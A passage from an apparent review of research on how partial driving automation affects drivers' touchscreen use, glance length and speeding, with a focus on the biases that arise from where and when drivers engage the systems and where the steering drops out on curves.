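The effect of automation on glances depended on speed and curvature. Ebel and colleagues tested for the same interactions in drivers' use of screen elements and gestures, but none was significant or significantly improved the models' predictions, so they dropped the interaction terms. Their models of the number of touches also omit these terms, although the 2023 study describes the tests only for the models of whether drivers used an element or gesture.

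With partial automation, the predicted number of touches in slow driving rises by 17 per cent on both straights (from 5.7 to 6.7) and curves (from 4.8 to 5.6). The percentages match because the model has no interactions and so applies the same proportional effect in all conditions. The match therefore isn't evidence that the proportional effect of automation is constant.

The null result makes a very large interaction less likely, at least for the elements drivers used most. It is harder to judge how large an interaction the tests could have missed, because Ebel and colleagues did not publish the estimates they dropped. Their model of long glances, fitted to the same sequences, gives a rough idea. In that model, the interaction between partial automation and curves at low speed had a standard error of 0.19 on the log-odds scale. With that precision, the odds ratios on curves and straights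 would have to differ by a factor of about 1.45 for the interaction to be significant. If the estimates for maps were similarly precise, an odds ratio on curves anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.3 would not differ significantly from an odds ratio of 1.6 on straights.

The results also do not establish that bends change automation's effect on looking but not its effect on touching. That would require directly comparing the interaction between automation and bends for looking with the one for touching, and the two are on different scales.

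### The missing hours

All these figures describe drivers who are already using the screen. The data don't include the time people drove without touching it, so they can't show how often drivers start tasks. The invented figures below show why this matters.

| Driving | Hours driven | Sequences | Touches per sequence | Sequences per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, straight | 10 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
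| Manual, curved | 5 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Automated, straight | 10 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Automated, curved | 2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |

Manual and automated driving each have 60 sequences on straights and 10 on curves, all with six touches, so the sequences alone show no difference between them. Per hour of driving, however, these drivers start using the screen two and a half times as often on curves when the automation is on, and no more often on straights. They mostly wait for the bend to end when driving manually, but almost stop waiting with automation. This is a strong interaction between automation and road curvature in tactical self-regulation.

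Ebel and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2022 study that drivers using partial automation are "more likely to engage in secondary touchscreen tasks", but they measured whether a sequence, once begun, included a map, a list or some other element. They contrast their result with Noble and colleagues' finding of no significant change in whether drivers did secondary tasks. The two findings don't conflict, because the fleet data can't show whether drivers became more likely to start a task. The 2023 abstract is worded more carefully and refers to more interactions "per touchscreen sequence".

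The same gap makes it hard to tell why partial automation's share of sequences rose sharply between the two studies. Drivers may have used the systems for more of their driving, or used the screen more often while the systems were on.

Mercedes-Benz could probably fill the gap, since its cars can log speed, steering angle and automation whether or not anyone is touching the screen. Researchers could then fit a model of this kind:

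log(expected starts) = log(minutes driven) + automation + speed + curve + interactions + trip

The term for minutes, called an offset, has a fixed coefficient of 1, so doubling the driving time doubles the expected number of starts. The other terms describe the rate per minute. An interaction term between automation and curves would show whether automation makes drivers less inclined to wait for a straight road.

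### Phone use per minute of driving

No published study appears to have measured how many tasks drivers start per minute across different levels of automation, speed and curvature. In their 2026 video study, Klauer and colleagues found that tasks were more frequent with partial automation on, but the published summary gives no breakdown by speed or curvature. Liu, Madigan and Sadraei (2024), in *Drivers’ engagement in NDRTs during automated driving linked to travelling speed*, studied automated driving in relation to speed and surrounding traffic, but not curvature. Jokinen and colleagues used a simulated driver that could in principle predict when people start tasks, but they compared it with the fleet only on glance length.

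The largest recent study that measured driving time is about hand-held phones, which the fleet's touchscreen logs do not cover. Reagan, Monfort and Cicchino (2026), in *Predicting cellphone manipulation based on magnitude of speeding*, used data from insurance apps on 593,454 US trips between July and October 2024. The apps counted a driver as handling the phone when it rotated significantly with its screen unlocked. The researchers divided handling time by driving time, using an offset like the one above, and left out driving more than 5 mph below the speed limit to exclude congestion.

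On motorways and similar roads, drivers handled their phones for 1.8 per cent of the time. This share rose by 12 per cent for every 5 mph (8 km/h) of extra speed relative to the limit, compared with 3.4 per cent on other main roads. On motorways with a 55 mph limit, drivers keeping to the limit handled their phones for 1.4 per cent of the time, and those more than 15 mph above it did so for 1.9 per cent.

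Earlier studies had instead found less phone use at higher speeds. According to Reagan and colleagues, Seaman, Gershon and colleagues (2022) found that drivers limited phone handling to lower speeds. The Swedish drivers described earlier were also less likely to start a phone task above 120 km/h. Reagan and colleagues point out that Seaman and colleagues included slow and stationary traffic. Including such traffic can make phone use appear to fall with speed, even if it rises with speed on the open road.

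The relationship between speed limit and phone handling also depended on the type of road. On motorways, phone handling was 9 to 11 per cent higher where the limit was 60 mph or more than where it was 55. On other main roads, it was highest where the limit was 25 or 30 mph.

Reagan and colleagues pooled driving time across many people, so these results don't show that driving faster makes a person pick up the phone. People who speed may be more willing to take other risks. In IIHS's *Drivers use their cellphones more when speeding, telematics data show* (2026), Reagan also suggests stress as a cause, because phone use rises during rush hour and the school run, when people may also hurry. The share of time spent handling a phone doesn't measure how often people picked it up.

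The apps did not record whether ACC or lane centring was on. If people using these systems drive faster and handle their phones more, automation could account for some of the link between phone use and speeding. The study did not measure curvature either, but researchers could estimate the radius of the road from the digital map to which the apps match each car's position. With the car's record of when the systems were on, they could also compare phone use per minute on the same bends, at similar speeds, with and without automation.

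## Where drivers switch the systems on, and how fast they then drive

In most experiments, researchers decide when the automation is on. In everyday driving, the driver decides, and the systems also switch off by themselves. Everyday driving with automation therefore tends to happen on different roads, in different traffic and at different speeds from manual driving, and researchers can mistake any of these differences for an effect of automation on attention.

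The most obvious influence on whether drivers use automation is the type of road. In *Measuring adult drivers' use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation*, Reagan, Hu and colleagues (2019) lent people a Range Rover Evoque or a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Drivers had automation on for 39.5 per cent of their mileage on interstates and other motorways, a larger share than on any other class of road. Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* found that most use in 47 Virginia Tech cars was on motorways. Use also varies within a type of road. In the simulator, drivers used ACC less in heavy traffic with roadworks.

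### Less use on sharper curves

Hu, Cicchino and colleagues (2022), in *Use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation on horizontal curves*, measured how drivers' use of these systems changed with the sharpness of the curve. They analysed interstate and other motorway driving in two 2016 Evoques and two 2017 S90s. All four cars had ACC, and the S90s also had Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. They grouped curves by the angle the road turns through in 100 feet, which is how American engineers express curvature.

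| Class | Turn per 100 feet | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Straight or flattest | Up to 1.5° | 1,164 m or more |
| Middle | 1.5° to 2.5° | 699 to 1,164 m |
| Sharpest | More than 2.5° | Under 699 m |

After allowing for traffic, Hu and colleagues estimated that drivers used ACC in the Evoque 71.6 per cent less on the sharpest curves than on the straightest roads. In the S90, use was 74.6 per cent lower for Pilot Assist and 66.3 per cent lower for ACC. These curves aren't very sharp, since a bend with a radius of 699 m requires a lateral acceleration of only 1.2 m/s² at 65 mph (105 km/h). The tighter of the two bends in the Toronto simulator, with a radius of 640 m, would fall in the same class.

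Hu and colleagues describe the results as falls in "likelihood", but they used logistic regression, so the percentages are probably falls in odds. The table shows what a 74.6 per cent fall in the odds would mean for different rates of use on straight roads.

| Use on straight roads | Use on the sharpest curves | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 70% |
| 50% | 20% | 59% |
| 80% | 50% | 37% |

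IIHS's *Curves constrain use of vehicle automation* (2021) describes the systems as up to 75 per cent "less likely to be active" on curves. If that figure is a reduction in odds, it is close to the percentage reduction in probability for a system drivers rarely use, but about twice that reduction for one they use most of the time.

The study also didn't separate drivers' decisions to turn the systems off from automatic deactivations, according to Aftermarket Matters' *Curves pose bump in the road for driving automation*, which gives the sample as 39 drivers. Lane centring can cut out when the driver turns the wheel or signals, or when the sensors lose the lane markings. ACC switches off when the driver brakes.

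Drivers were probably responsible for much of the fall. The Evoque had no lane centring to fail, yet its ACC use fell about as much as Pilot Assist use did. If the S90's steering had simply dropped out and left ACC running, driving with ACC alone should have become more common on sharp curves, but it became rarer. Drivers were probably braking for the bend or switching ACC off before they reached it. Either would be tactical self-regulation of the automation itself, and would mean that the recorded automated driving included few difficult bends.

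### The speed at which the steering drops out

In *Examining the effect of road horizontal alignment on the speed*, the Valencia road engineers García, Camacho-Torregrosa and Padovani Baez (2020) measured when a car's steering system switches itself off. They drove a 2017 BMW 520d through 178 curves at different speeds until they knew, to within 2 km/h, the highest speed at which the system stayed on in each curve. They averaged more than ten passes per curve and obtained usable results for 132. The radii come from a reconstruction of the road's geometry, so they don't depend on how far the driver turned the wheel.

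For curves up to about 900 m in radius, this formula fits the highest speed v, in km/h, for a radius of R metres:

v = 16.36 + 0.2299R − 0.0001274R²

| Radius | Highest speed with the steering on | Lateral acceleration at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 57 km/h | 1.3 m/s² |
| 300 m | 74 km/h | 1.4 m/s² |
| 450 m | 94 km/h | 1.5 m/s² |
| 640 m | 111 km/h | 1.5 m/s² |

The last column, calculated from the formula, shows that the steering stopped working at roughly half the 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration that partial automation may apply. On curves with a radius under 170 m, it didn't work at any speed the researchers tried. On curves with a radius under 450 m, the faster drivers would have had to drive slower than they normally do to keep the system on.

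This car could therefore not have supplied any automated driving on bends that require a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s² or more, the bends that would best test the steering-relief argument. Because of the limits, the automated driving available to study also depends on speed and curvature together. A data set can include automated driving on sharp bends and automated driving at high speed, but almost none on sharp bends at high speed.

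The same formula gives the BMW a limit of 115 km/h (71 mph) on a 699 m bend, close to the speed of free-flowing traffic on many American motorways. If the S90's limits were similar, dropouts, as well as drivers' decisions, could have contributed to the fall in Pilot Assist use.

The systems in newer cars still drop out on winding roads. In *A Bayesian approach to planning support on two-lane rural roads*, published in May 2026, López, Moll and colleagues tested a 2018 Audi Q2 and a 2022 Volkswagen Tiguan on 159 km of Spanish rural road. One driver took both cars along every section at the speed limit and left the systems on until they dropped out, so the driver's preferences did not affect the results. On sections that turned through less than 90 degrees per kilometre, equivalent to a continuous bend with a radius of about 640 m, the systems stayed on for over 90 per cent of the distance.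 On sections that turned through more than 360 degrees per kilometre, equivalent to a radius of about 160 m, the estimated share of the distance fell below 25 per cent.

The two cars did not differ significantly overall. The Tiguan's system, which slows the car for difficult bends, stayed on slightly more on the most winding sections. López and colleagues consider roads of middling curvature the most dangerous, because the systems work there for 60 to 90 per cent of the distance and drivers may not expect them to stop working. This is plausible, but the study did not measure where drivers looked.

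*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 60 car models, with much of the driving recorded in Florida from the summer of 2024. Sharp curves, faded lane markings and markings that barely contrasted with the road were among the factors most strongly associated with steering failures. The cars also drifted towards the outside of bends, whereas skilled human drivers moved slightly towards the inside. The average drift was small, at about 8 cm on a bend with a 100 m radius and 1 cm on one with a 640 m radius, if the published equation measures curvature in the usual units. Individual failures were much larger, and a Hyundai Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 metres wide on one sharp left-hand bend.

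Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars can't turn sharply enough because of safety limits on steering force or on how quickly the steering angle can change. But on ordinary motorway curves the average drift is too small for most people to notice, so people who use the systems on motorways may not learn from experience to be wary of bends.

### Problems in slow traffic

Low speed doesn't guarantee reliable automation either. The American Automobile Association's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) tested five 2024 models on congested Los Angeles motorways over five days in October 2024. The cars covered 1,708 miles at an average of 21.1 mph (34 km/h). Test drivers recorded 533 "notable events", in which they judged that the system had behaved abnormally or unsafely, and intervened in 85 per cent of them.

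| Average minutes between events | Three hands-on systems | Two hands-off systems | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any notable event | 6.7 | 20.1 | 9.1 |
| Poor response to a car cutting in | 19.1 | 42.0 | 24.4 |
| Poor lane centring | 24.2 | 64.3 | 32.2 |
| Lane centring or ACC switching off | 62.3 | 193.0 | 85.2 |

All five cars were driven on the same routes, and drivers rotated between them, so the gap between the hands-on and hands-off systems is unlikely to come from the roads or one driver's preferences. But only two of the cars had hands-off systems, so the gap may reflect those two models more than hands-off systems in general.

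The figures for the hands-off systems also leave out 126 prompts to hold the wheel, one every 15.3 minutes. According to AAA, these often came where markings were worn or where the road curved at higher speeds. The systems may therefore remind drivers to pay attention on the kind of road where researchers want to know what drivers do unprompted. A study of glances on bends would need to record these prompts, since researchers might otherwise credit shorter glances to the driver's own caution rather than to a prompt.

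These results don't fit well with the idea that drivers learn to be wary wherever the systems fail. In the Mercedes-Benz fleet, partial automation lengthened glances by the largest percentage on straight roads at speeds below 50 km/h, a category that includes traffic jams. AAA's drivers had to intervene about every eleven minutes in such traffic. The Mercedes systems may have coped better, and the fleet's expert drivers may have judged queues safe because crashes at low speed do less harm. Still, drivers could not safely assume that the car would manage alone at low speeds.

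### Faster driving with the systems on

Automation is also associated with higher speeds. In *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (2022), Monfort, Reagan and colleagues studied 40 Boston-area drivers of the same Evoques and S90s in free-flowing traffic. Drivers exceeded the limit 77 per cent of the time in manual driving, 95 per cent with ACC and 96 per cent when they added lane centring. When they sped, they also went slightly faster with the systems on. The differences were largest on motorways with a 55 mph limit.

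Once ACC was on, adding lane centring made almost no difference to speeding. Comparing ACC alone with partial automation is therefore useful for research on distraction, because speeding should differ little between the two. It will differ more when either is compared with manual driving.

Hands-free systems show a similar pattern. In *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman (2025) followed 24 people for a month each. Half drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot and half drove a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system. On motorways, spells of speeding lasted 2.9 times as long with partial automation as in manual driving, and the average excess over the limit was 1.3 times as large. Typical excesses were around 4 mph, so drivers exceeded the limit by only about 1 mph more with partial automation.

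The first figure partly reflects how steadily ACC holds its speed. Someone driving manually whose speed wavers around the limit will speed in many short spells, while ACC set 2 mph above the limit produces a single long spell. Longer spells are also not necessarily faster. Among 15 drivers of the MIT S90s, the longest type of speeding spell was more common with the systems on, but spells of that type averaged 1.7 mph faster in manual driving.

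Virginia Tech's recordings suggest a larger difference in speed. Klauer and colleagues found that drivers new to partial automation travelled 4.56 mph (7.3 km/h) faster when it was active than when it was available but inactive, and experienced users 2.66 mph faster. Antin and colleagues found that drivers in their seventies also set speeds above the limit more often with the systems active. These comparisons weren't restricted to free-flowing traffic, so the gap may partly reflect drivers switching the systems off in slow traffic. The Boston result is better evidence that automation itself makes people drive faster, although drivers may still have turned it on when they already wanted to go fast.

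### An effect that comes only from the choice of road

The invented figures below show how drivers' choice of where to use automation can make it appear to affect how long their glances last. In each class of road, glances last as long with automation as without it. Drivers have the systems on for 60 per cent of glances on gentle roads and 28 per cent on sharp bends. This fall in the odds of use is close to the one Hu and colleagues found.

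| Road | Mean glance, manual or automated | Manual glances | Automated glances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight or gentle | 1.20 s | 240 | 360 |
| Middling bends | 1.00 s | 120 | 80 |
| Sharp bends | 0.70 s | 144 | 56 |

Averaged over all roads, the manual glance lasts 1.01 seconds:

(240 × 1.20 + 120 × 1.00 + 144 × 0.70) / 504 = 1.01

The same calculation for automated driving gives 1.11 seconds, which is 10 per cent longer. Switching automation on does not change glance length. The whole difference arises because 73 per cent of glances in automated driving come from gentle roads, compared with 48 per cent in manual driving.

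Separating straight roads from curved ones reduces the error but creates a false interaction. If researchers combine the moderate and sharp bends, the average glance on curves lasts 0.84 seconds in manual driving and 0.88 with automation. Automation then appears to lengthen glances by 5 per cent on curves and not at all on straights. This difference arises only because the curves driven with automation were gentler, but a reader could take it as evidence that glances lengthen when automation relieves drivers of steering.

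The same bias can't explain the main effect in the Mercedes-Benz cars. Glances in those cars were about 13 per cent shorter on curves than on straights. Even if drivers had used automation only on straights and driven manually only on curves, that difference would have made automated glances just 15 per cent longer, not the 36 per cent that Ebel and colleagues estimated. They also adjusted for curvature, which leaves less for this bias to explain. Drivers' choices about when to use automation could still matter if they depended on traffic or type of road, because the cars recorded neither.

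The interaction with road curvature is more vulnerable because the fleet data's broad "curved" category would tend to compare automated driving on gentler bends with manual driving on sharper ones, which would exaggerate how distracting automation is on curves. Ebel and colleagues found a smaller effect on mean glance duration on curves, and this finding holds because correcting the bias would make the effect smaller still. The sixfold increase in the odds of a long glance that they found on fast curves is less certain. The steering drops out when high speed and a sharp bend combine, so the sharpest of those fast curves may appear almost entirely in the manual data.

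### Speed as both a cause and an effect

Researchers can account for differences in speed by comparing manual and automated driving at the same speed. This helps when speed reflects traffic. For example, if drivers turn the systems off in queues, matching for speed keeps researchers from comparing manual driving in queues with automated driving on open road.

But automation causes some of the difference in speed, and matching removes that part too. Suppose a manual driver looks away for 1.00 second at 110 km/h, and automation lengthens the glance by 30 per cent at any given speed but also raises the speed to 117 km/h. Suppose too that the driver shortens the glance by 1 per cent at the higher speed.

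| Condition | Glance | Speed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1.00 s | 110 km/h | 30.6 m |
| Automated, matched for speed | 1.30 s | 110 km/h | 39.7 m |
| Automated, as actually driven | 1.29 s | 117 km/h | 41.8 m |

A comparison at equal speed finds that automation adds 9.2 metres of travel without looking at the road. The real increase is 11.3 metres, so matching on speed misses nearly a fifth of it. Matching slightly overstates the increase in glance duration, at 30 per cent instead of 29. These figures assume that glances shorten by 1 per cent when drivers go 7 km/h faster, which is realistic. In the Mercedes data, manual glances on straights were only 6 per cent shorter above 100 km/h than at 50 to 100 km/h, and the typical speeds in those bands differ by far more than 7 km/h.

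Matching for speed can also change which people are compared. In the Boston study, almost everyone exceeded the limit with ACC on, whereas nearly a quarter of free-flowing manual driving was within it. Comparing only driving above the limit therefore compares ordinary drivers using automation with manual drivers who are, on average, less cautious. In the insurance-app data, people who sped more also handled their phones more, so this comparison would make automation look less distracting than it is.

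The difficulty remains even with wide speed bands. A driver who would choose 95 km/h manually might choose 102 km/h with automation, which would move them from the fleet study's middle band to its top one. Each band would then contain somewhat different drivers and roads depending on whether the systems were on, and this could create or hide an interaction.

Researchers who want to know how automation changes glances at a given speed should adjust for speed, along with traffic and measures of drivers' usual caution. If they want to know what happens when people get the systems, they should leave out the driver's own speed, because automation can change it, and adjust for conditions it can't change, such as the speed limit and the speed of surrounding traffic. The owners' analysis from Virginia Tech matched samples by speed, so its odds ratios estimate the effect of automation at a given speed.

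### Making the comparison fairer

Comparing the same driver on the same bend removes stable differences between people and roads, but it only works for drivers who sometimes use the system there and sometimes don't. A commuter who passes a bend twice a day for 20 working days, with automation on 28 per cent of the time, provides about 11 automated passes and 29 manual ones, and most of these 40 passes will include no secondary task. The comparison also doesn't account for why the driver switches the system off on a particular day. If the driver takes over when it rains or a lorry is alongside, the manual passes will still be the harder ones.

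Randomly assigning automation-free days, as in the Utah commuting study, also deals with that problem, provided researchers compare all driving on the two kinds of day. But drivers use automation for only part of their driving on the days when it is allowed. Suppose they use it for the shares in the invented example, 60 per cent of driving on gentle roads and 28 per cent on sharp bends, and that it adds 0.30 seconds to a glance whenever it is on. The average difference between days would be 0.18 seconds on gentle roads but only 0.08 on sharp bends. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 4.6 times as many glances, and sharp bends are also rarer.

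Dividing each difference by the share of use recovers the 0.30 seconds. This works only if access to automation affects glances solely through its use. A driver who saves messages for a day when the car can steer would violate that assumption. The result also applies only to drivers who would use the system, and only on the bends where they would use it.

The "available but inactive" baseline is easier to apply because it needs no instructions to drivers. On bends, it should remove the bias from system dropouts but not the bias from drivers' own choices. Because Hu and colleagues couldn't separate the two, nobody knows how much of the bias on motorway curves this baseline removes. It also depends on the car's own record of availability, which may still show the system as available when the steering is about to fail halfway round a bend.

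Map-based radii would remove the false interaction in the invented example, which came from grouping unlike bends. Three classes may not be enough with real data, since a class such as "under 699 m" still mixes bends the steering can handle with bends it can't. If researchers used the radius itself, together with speed, they could compare bends that require the same lateral acceleration. The speed should come from before the bend or from the posted limit, because a car like the Tiguan slows down in the bend, so its speed there is partly a result of the automation.

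Random assignment and map-based radii work well together because random assignment accounts for drivers' reasons for using the systems, and map-based radii account for differences between bends. Neither method can be used to measure how automation affects glances in bends where the automated steering won't stay on, which in the 2017 BMW meant every bend with a radius below 170 m.
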